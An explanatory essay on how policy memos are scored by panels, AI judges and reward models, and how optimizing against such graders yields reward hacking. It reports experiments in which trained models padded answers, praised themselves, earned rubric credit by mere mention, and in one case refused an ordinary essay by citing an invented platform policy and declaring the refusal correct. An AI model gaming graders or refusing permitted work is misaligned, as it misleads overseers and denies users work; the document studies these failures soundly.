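# Style over substance in graded policy memos

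## What is a policy memo, and how is one graded?

A policy memo is a short document that sets out a decision, the options, the evidence and a recommendation for someone who must choose. Civil servants write memos for ministers, staff write them for mayors and chief executives, and public policy students write them as graded assignments. Language models now draft them too. To assess memos, or to train a model to write better ones, a panel of people or another language model usually reads each memo and scores it. But a memo can have the features graders look for, such as a long list of considerations, careful-sounding caveats and a firm recommendation, without showing better judgment.

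In *Writing Policy Memos*, a note to his Harvard students, Stone (2005) says that a memo should help readers make better decisions than they would without it. Usually the writer knows the subject and the reader has the authority to decide, and the parts of a memo follow from that division. Harvard Kennedy School's *How to Write a Policy Memo* uses the example of a crowded school district. The writer first turns a vague issue into a measured problem, such as elementary classes being five pupils over their limit next year. The opening paragraph gives both the problem and the recommendation because the superintendent has little time to read. The writer then explains the causes or consequences of the overcrowding and tests the options against criteria. Extra desks are cheap, but the writer rejects them on political and operational grounds. Classroom aides are the best short-term option. For the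 long term, the superintendent has to weigh the cost of new classrooms against the political consequences of redrawing the district.

Duke University also lists counterarguments, caveats and reservations among the things a memo should include, and Stone gives an example of a useful caveat. The example concerns whether drug-testing people after arrest helps predict who will break the conditions of their release. Stone prefers a version that mentions a Washington study with some evidence that it does, and then explains that five later sites found little or no benefit, over one that simply asserts that testing does not help. The preferred version shows readers how strong the evidence is and prepares them to respond when an opponent cites the Washington study.

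### Two memos on a congestion charge

Suppose a city council must decide whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. The charge would raise 20 million a year and cost 18 million a year to collect. Two analysts write to the council.

Memo A covers every consideration, from air quality to shopkeepers' worries. Its author adds caveats and strongly recommends the charge, but never compares the 18 million with the 20 million. Memo B fits on one page. Its author subtracts one from the other, finds a net gain of 2 million a year and prefers higher parking prices. The author also gives a 70% probability that the charge's net revenue will stay under 5 million, and states what would change the advice.

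Memo B may not be right. A council that cares more about emptier streets than about money might accept a charge that barely pays for itself, and then Memo A's recommendation could be the better one. But a council that relied on Memo A would not know it was making that trade.

Substance here means whatever makes a memo a better guide to the decision: true claims, the factors that matter, sound weighing and justified confidence. Style is how the memo reads, including its length, layout and tone, and how thorough or balanced it seems. Clarity and structure are virtues when they help the reader decide. If Memo B had put the 2 million in an annex, the council might have missed it. Stone recommends headings and bullet points because busy readers skim, but adds that bullets lose their value once they hold too much of the argument. Harvard Kennedy School also says the first half of a memo should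 evoke urgency, which helps the reader only if the problem is urgent.

### Why advice has no answer key

The obvious way to grade the two memos would be to wait and see who was right, but some policy questions can be graded immediately. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. Most are multiple-choice or true/false, and AI judges mark the open-ended replies from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. This works for questions about what an existing policy requires, but not for whether this city should charge its drivers, because nobody has a reference answer to that question.

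Outcomes also come late. The State Services Commission's *Looping the Loop* (1999), which drew on interviews with senior policy managers in New Zealand, describes an agency that proposed a five-year evaluation because international evidence showed that results would take that long to appear. The agency complained that the Treasury had cut the evaluation to three years. Ministers change in the meantime, and new ones tend to take less interest in evaluations that began under their predecessors.

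Graders also can't observe the outcome of an option the decision-maker rejects. If the council raises parking prices, it will never see how the same years would have gone with a charge. As one of the New Zealand managers put it, "You never have a control". Memo B's 70% forecast has this problem because it is about the charge. If the council takes the memo's advice and does without one, nobody will find out whether net revenue would have stayed under 5 million.

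Suppose instead that the council brings in the charge and nets 6 million. Memo B's 70% estimate may still have been right, since events with a 30% chance happen often. A recession or a new rail line could also outweigh the effect of the charge in either direction, so the result alone doesn't show whether the advice was good.

The State Services Commission wanted departments to build evaluation of outcomes into their advice from the start, but only 7% of the policy proposals in its sample of Cabinet papers included any later review of results. That figure is from the 1990s and practice may have improved, but the lack of a control for comparison is a permanent problem, so in most cases a grader can judge only the text.

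### How a panel scores a memo

New Zealand has published both its rubric (a list of criteria for scoring a text) and its instructions for the people who apply it. The Policy Project's *Policy Quality Framework* (2025) comes from a unit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It has sixteen elements under four standards:

- Context: why the decision-maker is getting this paper now, how it fits their priorities, and what earlier advice and decisions preceded it.
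- Analysis: the problem and its scale, the methods and evidence, the options with their likely costs and benefits, the limits of the work, the views of those with a stake, and the implications for Māori and the Treaty of Waitangi.
- Advice: a preferred option with reasons, frankness even where it challenges the minister's first preference, the probability and size of the risks, and clear, concise writing.
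- Action: the next steps, the plan for delivery, and how anyone will monitor the results.

Australia's public service works with strikingly similar standards, according to ANZSOG, the school of government that the two countries share.

The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) describes the procedure. Each year, every agency with a budget for policy work has a panel score a random sample of the papers it has already delivered. Three to five assessors are usually enough, and they may come from inside the agency, outside it or both. Each assessor reads the papers alone and ticks yes, no or not applicable for each element. The panel then meets to debate each paper's strengths and weaknesses and agree on one score out of five, without using a formula to convert the ticks. The panel may note that a paper had a very tight deadline, but it doesn't adjust the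 score for this.

| Score | Level | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable | Lacks basic information and analysis; serious risk of a poor decision |
| 2 | Poor | Explains the issue but has serious gaps; should not have gone out |
| 3 | Acceptable | Meets the standards overall, with some shortfalls |
| 4 | Good | Meets all the relevant standards; small changes would add polish |
| 5 | Outstanding | Meets them all and adds something extra; a polished product |

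Panels often give half points. *Policy Advice Quality* (Yeabsley, 2025) describes results from NZIER, a research institute that has audited New Zealand's policy advice for more than 25 years. In recent years, more than 40% of the papers it reviewed scored 3.5. Agencies have made the easy gains, such as better proofreading and shorter papers, and very weak papers have become rarer, but the average score shows no sustained rise. The scores matter to agencies because each agency sets a target for its average and publishes the result in its annual report.

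Most of this rubric concerns substance. Only one of the sixteen elements is mainly about prose quality, although polish comes up again at the top of the scale. A panel that applied the rubric strictly would mark Memo A down, since the Policy Project asks for the likely scale of costs and benefits and for the trade-offs between options. It would credit Memo B for attaching a probability to its main forecast. But a single page leaves little room for the views of different communities or a monitoring plan, so Memo B would probably get some noes too. Which memo rated higher would depend on how the panel weighed those gaps.

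### AI judges, reward models and the rubric score

Panels are slow. The Policy Project suggests four three-hour meetings for 30 papers, on top of the reading. An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares texts, can get through thousands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three common formats. The judge can score a single text, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It can also pick the better of two texts or compare a text with a reference answer. Policy advice rarely comes with a reference answer, so an AI judge will mostly score memos one at a time or compare them in pairs.

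A rubric gives the judge something more definite to check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge decide separately whether a response met each criterion, recording 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all the weights:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

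Here w is a criterion's weight and c is the judge's score, either 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Below are the two memos on a made-up rubric with those weights, assuming Memo B's author had no room for the second and third items.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
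|---|---|---|---|
| Compares revenue with the cost of collection | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Names the groups that the charge would affect | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Describes what other cities have done | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids false claims | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

The memos tie, even though the rubric marks the missing comparison as essential. With equal weights, Memo A would win 0.75 to 0.50. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. Under equal weights, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

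Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating, much as a New Zealand panel moves from ticks to a score. This method did best overall in their experiments, but it makes it harder to see why a text got its score.

A reward model learns from preference data to give a text a numerical score, without a written rubric. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. For each prompt, people or automated checks mark one of two responses as better. The model learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability that the first response is preferred is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being preferred. Nobody has to say why one response was better, so if the people choosing between memos tend to like the longer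 one, the model can learn to give longer memos higher scores.

People use all of these scores in similar ways. They compare models by their average scores, draft many answers and keep the one that scores highest, filter examples for a later model to learn from, and train models directly on the score.

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, did the first two with policy briefs. An AI judge rated briefs by 13 models on depth, unsupported claims, readability and how usable the recommendations were. Another model filtered 140,000 pairs of scientific papers and policy documents down to the 639 in which the document centred on the paper, then rewrote those documents in the style of expert briefs. The researchers trained three models on these pairs. The largest model's average score rose from 71.4 to 73.4 across the whole benchmark, but fell from 84.8 to 81.5 on the tasks that involve writing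 a brief or its sections. Each brief summarises a single paper, so the judge can check the brief's claims against that paper, which it could not do with a memo on a congestion charge.

For the third use, Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 responses to each medical or scientific prompt. A judge scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the model towards those that scored well. Compared with training on a judge's bare 1-to-10 rating, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Because the science test has an answer key, better presentation alone is unlikely to explain the gain there. Whether the same would hold for memos can only be inferred, and the gains may be uneven across a rubric. When *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on rubric scores for following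 complex instructions, the criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some of those for content and factual accuracy remained unresolved.

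## How does optimizing against a grader change what gets written?

A council that orders 16 drafts of its congestion memo and reads only the one with the highest score is optimizing against a grader. So is a company that trains a model on the scores, or an analyst who revises until the marker is happy. The term covers any process that keeps what scores well. A simple model helps to show when this makes memos better:

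score = true quality + grader bias + noise

True quality is how well the memo guides the decision. Grader bias is the points a grader adds or subtracts for features such as length or a confident tone, whether or not they help the reader. Noise is luck, such as getting a tired assessor. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms to describe AI judges. Reward hacking is a rise in the score that comes from features the grader favours rather than from quality.

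### Picking the best of 16 drafts

If the scores of 16 drafts follow a bell curve, the best one will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that lead is quality depends on how widely quality and bias vary between drafts, and on whether they go together. Let q be the standard deviation of quality, b that of bias and r the correlation between them. Leaving noise out, the expected gain in quality is

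1.77 × (q² + rqb) / √(q² + b² + 2rqb)

The table sets q to 1, so the gains are in standard deviations of quality.

| Grader | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1.77 | 0 |
| Bias varies as much as quality, no correlation | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Bias varies twice as much, no correlation | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| Bias varies twice as much, correlation of -0.6 | -0.22 | 3.07 |

When the standard deviation of a grader's bias is twice that of memo quality and the two are uncorrelated, 80% of the rise in score from choosing the highest-scoring draft is reward hacking. The chosen memo is still better than the average draft, though by less than if the grader were fair. Quality falls only if the features the grader favours trade off strongly enough against it. The correlation between bias and quality must be below -0.5 if bias has twice the spread, and quality can't fall at all if their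 spreads are equal.

A page limit could create such a trade-off. If the congestion memo has to fit on two pages, every paragraph about shopkeepers' worries leaves less space to compare the 18 million with the 20 million.

Noise only makes the gains smaller. If it varies as much as quality and bias do, and all three are independent, the gain in quality falls from 1.25 to 1.02. A second score from the same grader would also reveal luck in the winning draft's first score, but not bias, because only the bias would repeat.

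In this model, ordering more drafts multiplies all the gains by the same factor, so an improvement never turns into harm, though with real graders it can. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, as the number of drafts grows, true quality either rises steadily, falls from the start, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In practice, researchers typically see it rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues compare this pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly warns that more drafts make it easier to find one that exploits the grader's errors.

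In a memo, the first three caveats may tell the council something useful, but the twentieth makes the others harder to find. A grader that gives credit for each caveat might therefore choose well from five drafts but badly from a thousand. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best number of drafts, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of texts. For policy advice, the nearest substitute for those scores would be expert opinion.

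### A judge with a known bias

In practice, a grader's score combines quality and bias, and nobody can see the two separately. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, where they could separate them by adding the bias themselves. One AI judge scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1, which gives the "clean" score. Another judge checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature, and adds 0.5 if it does. A small, 4-billion-parameter model then trains on the total. The clean judge may have biases of its own, but when two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average.

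Wang and colleagues tested four features: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed structure. They ran each on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs. Reward hacking appeared in six of them, where the total score kept rising after the clean score had stalled or begun to fall. The two exceptions were warm closings in the instruction task and the fixed structure in the health task. The researchers suspect that the model wrote these too rarely for training to reinforce them, and that a longer run might have produced reward hacking there too.

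They dated the start of hacking to the training step by which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the total and clean scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means good answers contained the feature more often than weaker ones.

| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
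|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Warm closings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner for features that more often accompanied good answers. A likely reason is that training towards good answers also makes their usual features more common, so the bonus has more instances to reinforce. The evidence is thin, with only three runs per task, and the order doesn't hold when the two tasks are pooled. In the health task, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also made hacking with particular words begin earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133.

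All six models did worse than models trained on the clean score alone, which reached 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and 47.4 on the health benchmark. The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8, and two of the health models finished slightly above it despite the hacking. That fits the arithmetic above, in which a biased grader can still improve the work. In both tasks, self-praise had the lowest odds ratio in the table, took the longest to appear and did the most damage.

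Some of the damage did not show up in another AI judge's scores. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers in pairs, the instruction model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the one trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's judge may also favour self-praise.

### Features that accompany good memos

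Caveats and headings accompany good policy work. An analyst who understands the evidence knows where it is weak, and one who has thought through the options can usually set them out under clear headings. If CHERRL's pattern holds for memos, a model trained on graded memos should therefore pick up both early. For a while, the score, the number of caveats and the quality of the memos might all rise together, so nobody would have a reason to object.

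Trouble would come later, when the model can add caveats without doing the work that used to produce them. Stone's caveat about drug testing was useful because it described what happened at five later sites, but a grader that merely favours caveats would give as much credit to "the evidence is mixed." All of this is an inference from health answers and instruction following, since nobody seems to have measured which features accompany good memos the way Wang and colleagues did for their tasks.

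In CHERRL, the small model's difficulty producing a fixed structure slowed hacking. After hacking began, that structure spread more gradually than the other features, and the model could produce it only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the others. This difficulty would probably not slow hacking in memos, because the much larger models that now draft them have little trouble with layout.

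In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length, whereas CHERRL's judges also gave credit for good answers. The average response grew from 107 to 193 words, and accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance level, to 7%.

After training, most responses no longer contained an answer. The share that gave one in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of room, because the answer had to come last and responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell which. The trained model was right on 66% of the 35 or so questions it answered, compared with 56% before training, so its legal ability may well have survived. A memo usually opens with its recommendation, so padding is unlikely to displace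 it, but could more easily displace the weighing of costs and benefits further down.

### Judges that reason before they score

A better judge is the obvious remedy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that write out their reasoning first. They trained small judges to match the scores of a larger "gold standard" model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained other models on the small judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

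The judges that scored straight away all led to reward hacking. Most models trained on them eventually received the top mark of 9 from their own judge, while their marks from the gold-standard judge fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard marks peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the largest of these judges a rubric for each question raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the models trained on it still ended up hacking.

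The reasoning judges only seemed to solve the problem. Models trained on the better ones earned higher and higher marks from the gold-standard judge as well, but when one of these models was asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused. It cited a made-up platform policy against such essays and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. The model used the same strategy in all of the 100 or so outputs that the researchers inspected.

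Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this trick, but the judge still gave high marks. The same model won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and ranked above Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Still, the case shows that a second AI judge is a weak check on the first if they share a bias.

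Judges that compare outputs in pairs had a different weakness. A model trained against such a judge wrote extra requirements into its response and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own. A memo writer could similarly restate the council's question as one that the memo answers well.

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary texts did little to predict these results. The largest judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a much smaller reasoning judge did, at 87.8 against 85.9. Yet models trained on the larger judge ended up scoring poorly by the gold standard, while those trained on the smaller one still scored well. An agency that tests an AI judge by comparing its marks with a panel's on past memos won't learn how the judge handles later memos that are optimized against it, because nobody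 optimized the past ones that way.

### Selection, training and revising by hand

Picking the best of 16 drafts would almost never have turned up a refusal with an invented policy attached, because selection only chooses among texts the model already writes. Training changes the model, so each round builds on the habits from the last. If the case with the -0.6 correlation went on for five rounds with the same spreads, quality would fall by 1.1 standard deviations instead of 0.22. The real loss would probably be smaller, because drafts tend to become more alike as training goes on.

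The outputs a grader selects can also become training data. *GUIDE* (2025) describes a model that gives advice on research ideas. The model writes several pieces of advice, a scoring system picks the best ones, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Part of the score is how closely the wording matches that of human reviews, so advice can score higher by sounding like a review.

The experiments above don't cover a person who revises to please a marker, so what follows is inference. An analyst may learn that a panel favours caveats from a public rubric or a colleague, without the hundreds of training steps a model needs. But the analyst gets far fewer scores to learn from. New Zealand's panels see only a sample of papers, after the minister has received them, so the analyst can't test one version after another. The analyst may also know when a new caveat is empty, and care what the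 council decides. An analyst is therefore probably quicker than a model in training to adopt the obvious features a panel favours, and less likely to end up with something as strange as the invented policy.

### Training on policy text

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on grades for policy memos. In the nearest work on policy text, Bao and colleagues trained a model on their own policy questions, most of which have set answers. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for evaluating recommendations that models draw from reports.

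Wu and colleagues had their models imitate policy briefs that another model had selected and polished. The smallest model's score on writing tasks, which a judge graded, rose from 65.8 to 77.6. On tests with set answers, its score for checking claims against a paper rose from 76.3 to 80.6, while its score for understanding fell from 47.7 to 44.3, a drop that could be chance. The judge's scores for the model's writing therefore improved much more than its measured grasp of the material.

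Long research reports are the closest match to memos in form. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write these reports. The main reward is a weighted average of the model's scores on each rubric item, from 0 to 4, and smaller rewards cover format, citation quality and the use of search tools. The same method could apply to memos with few changes.

Training on a rubric doesn't have to make texts longer. In the instruction-following run in *Autorubric*, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined, while response length showed no clear trend. That run lasted only 50 steps, though, and the earliest hacking in CHERRL began at step 68.

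## Why do highly graded memos list every consideration?

Someone writing a rubric for the congestion memo could list in a few minutes what it should contain: the expected revenue, air quality, shopkeepers, drivers on low incomes, and what other cities have done. These are presence criteria, which a memo meets by including something. Listing everything that could go wrong would take far longer. The memo might mistake revenue for profit, count the same benefit twice, cite a city that has nothing in common with this one, or spend a page on road signs. An absence criterion, which a memo meets by avoiding a fault, can cover many of these at once if it is as broad as "makes no false claims". But the grader then has to check every sentence, which takes more work than finding one that mentions shopkeepers.

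*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from its training rubrics. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require something to be absent carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Rubrics for reports and memos seem to lean the same way. The rubric in *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, has 66 items on coverage and 35 on quality. Most of the sixteen elements in New Zealand's framework name something a paper should contain.

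A rubric can penalise faults more heavily than this. Wu and colleagues told their judge to penalise long sentences and fluff, deduct heavily for unsupported numbers, and score vague advice no higher than 2 out of 5. The judge could check each policy brief against its source paper.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions and, separately, science questions. In each field they trained it once with a weak AI judge applying the rubrics and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel was three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in the training.

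Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated how many of them the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So by the end, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine was for things that no panel member thought the answer had done. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with the weak judge, got higher scores from the panel than the small model did, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

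HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When the weak judge did the training, this likelihood stopped rising around when the panel's scores peaked, although the weak judge's scores kept rising.

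In the same test, showing the untrained model the medical rubric raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75, whereas training with the weak judge never raised it above 0.38. The model could already cover most of the items once it knew what they were. An analyst who has read a published rubric may likewise be able to cover most of its items.

### How a mention earns credit

Across the four training runs, the training judge gave credit in 53,447 cases where the whole panel refused it. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort these cases into three kinds of mistake. The examples in the table are invented.

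| What the judge accepted | Share | Example from a congestion memo |
|---|---|---|
| Part of what the criterion required | 36.0% | The memo gives the revenue and the cost of collection, but doesn't compare them |
| Something the answer never stated | 34.6% | The memo says shopkeepers are worried, and the judge infers that it predicts a loss of trade |
| Something on the same topic, but less precise or different | 29.4% | The criterion requires an estimate of the cost to low-income drivers, and the memo has a paragraph on fairness |

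The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge would therefore reward memos less often for merely mentioning a consideration, but would probably still do so sometimes.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested the same weakness by deleting text. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had a language model remove everything that satisfied it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, and both judges are small models, but people often use small judges for training because they are cheap. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where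 the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but it still got the credit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test how each change affected the rubric score. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than paraphrasing an answer changed it. A memo scored this way could gain more by mentioning a bus lane than it would lose by omitting its main recommendation. In science, however, where the criteria required things like a derivation, naming items added nothing to the score.

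### Better coverage, worse answers

A strong judge removes many of these mistakes, but the answers can still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that had trained with the strong judge and had the three panel members compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without using the rubric:

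| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

The trained model satisfied 42.5% of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Its answers nearly tripled in length.

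Answers that satisfied more presence criteria scored lower on factual correctness. They contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The judges' instructions tied the correctness score to the number of errors, so a longer answer would lose marks even if its claims were as reliable as those in a shorter one. The instructions also said that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter answer with none. That standard is reasonable for advice, since one false figure can mislead a council, but it means the judges weren't neutral about length. Other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

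There are other reasons for caution. The reference graders are themselves models and may share blind spots with the judges they check, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts tend to agree with each other. Each training run happened only once. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by just 0.24. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model on a different mix of criteria to see whether the damage went away.

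Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same reversal with a different training judge. They say an ordinary rubric score measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, but not precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Training on medical rubrics raised recall from 22.6% to 35.7% but cut precision from 46.6% to 25.5%. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the trained model's to the original model's only 3.1% of the time, though it used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges.

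The examples show what low precision looks like. When asked about a cough, the trained model gave a full answer, wished the patient well, signed off, and then started answering again several times. On a physics problem, it found the right answer and then added a "verification" step that contradicted that answer.

### What happens when correctness counts for more?

One apparently easy fix is to give absence criteria more weight. Suppose the council scores its two memos on ten equal criteria. Nine require the memo to include something: the revenue, a recommendation, an alternative, a risk, air quality, shopkeepers, low-income drivers, other cities and a monitoring plan. The tenth requires it to make no false claims. Suppose too that Memo A's author has added a section on public transport and promised 20 million a year for buses there, even though 18 million of that would go on collecting the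 charge.

Memo A meets all nine presence criteria and fails the tenth, so it scores 0.9. Memo B meets the first four and makes no false claims, so it scores 0.5. If the correctness criterion has weight w and the others each have weight 1, the scores are

Memo A = 9 / (9 + w)

Memo B = (4 + w) / (9 + w)

Memo B wins only if w is above 5, which means that correctness has to carry more than 36% of the total weight.

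| Weight of correctness | Memo A | Memo B | Memo A without the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Reweighting can therefore change which of two finished memos wins, but it barely changes what a writer should do to win. Memo A's author can get a perfect score at any weight by deleting the sentence about buses, without cutting any list or comparing the 18 million with the 20 million. Memo B's author can get a perfect score only by adding the five missing items.

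A heavier penalty for errors may not discourage padding either. Suppose each new paragraph satisfies one presence criterion, worth 1 point, and has a 10% chance of introducing a false claim, and the judge catches half of all false claims. If the penalty is w points, applied once per memo, a new paragraph in a memo with no errors so far adds 1 point and loses an average of 0.05w, so it raises the expected score if w is below 20. After the judge has caught one false claim, further false claims don't lower the score.

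Reweighting has also done little in experiments. When Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of absence criteria, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on their own test questions and fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a broader attempt that tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting or duplicate items, and penalised needless tests. The researchers used physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training to measure how appropriate the answers were. The untrained model scored 54.1 out of 100, a model trained on the ordinary rubric scored 26.0, and one trained on the reweighted rubric scored 25.3.

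### Missing criteria or adding up points?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mostly blames adding up the points, because a model can then make up for missing the one decision that matters by earning points on easy items.

To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the points combined. When a model got credit for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them, its appropriateness score was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the whole list and gave a single overall mark, the score was 36.7. A tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter, but the score was only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the low score.

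So addition seems to be part of the problem, but these changes recovered only about a third of the loss. Adding a criterion that asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised the ordinary rubric's score to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because the new criterion closely resembled what the physicians' criteria check and carried much more weight than a typical item. Both explanations are probably partly right.

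New Zealand's panels are partly protected from rewarding memos just for listing every consideration, because they agree on one score without adding up their ticks. An AI judge that scores memos with a weighted sum would lack that protection.

The size of the effect for memos is less clear, because the results varied a lot between kinds of text. In writing tasks, training on an ordinary rubric raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, appropriateness fell by 11 points, and the same judges disagreed, one overwhelmingly preferring the trained model and the other the original. On a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is part of the goal, adding up the points worked slightly better than the researchers' own alternative. A memo is a piece of writing and often needs breadth, but like a medical consultation,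 it is for someone who has to act on it. My guess is that long lists do more harm in a memo than in an essay, but no experiment has tested this.

### AI-generated objectives for policy decisions

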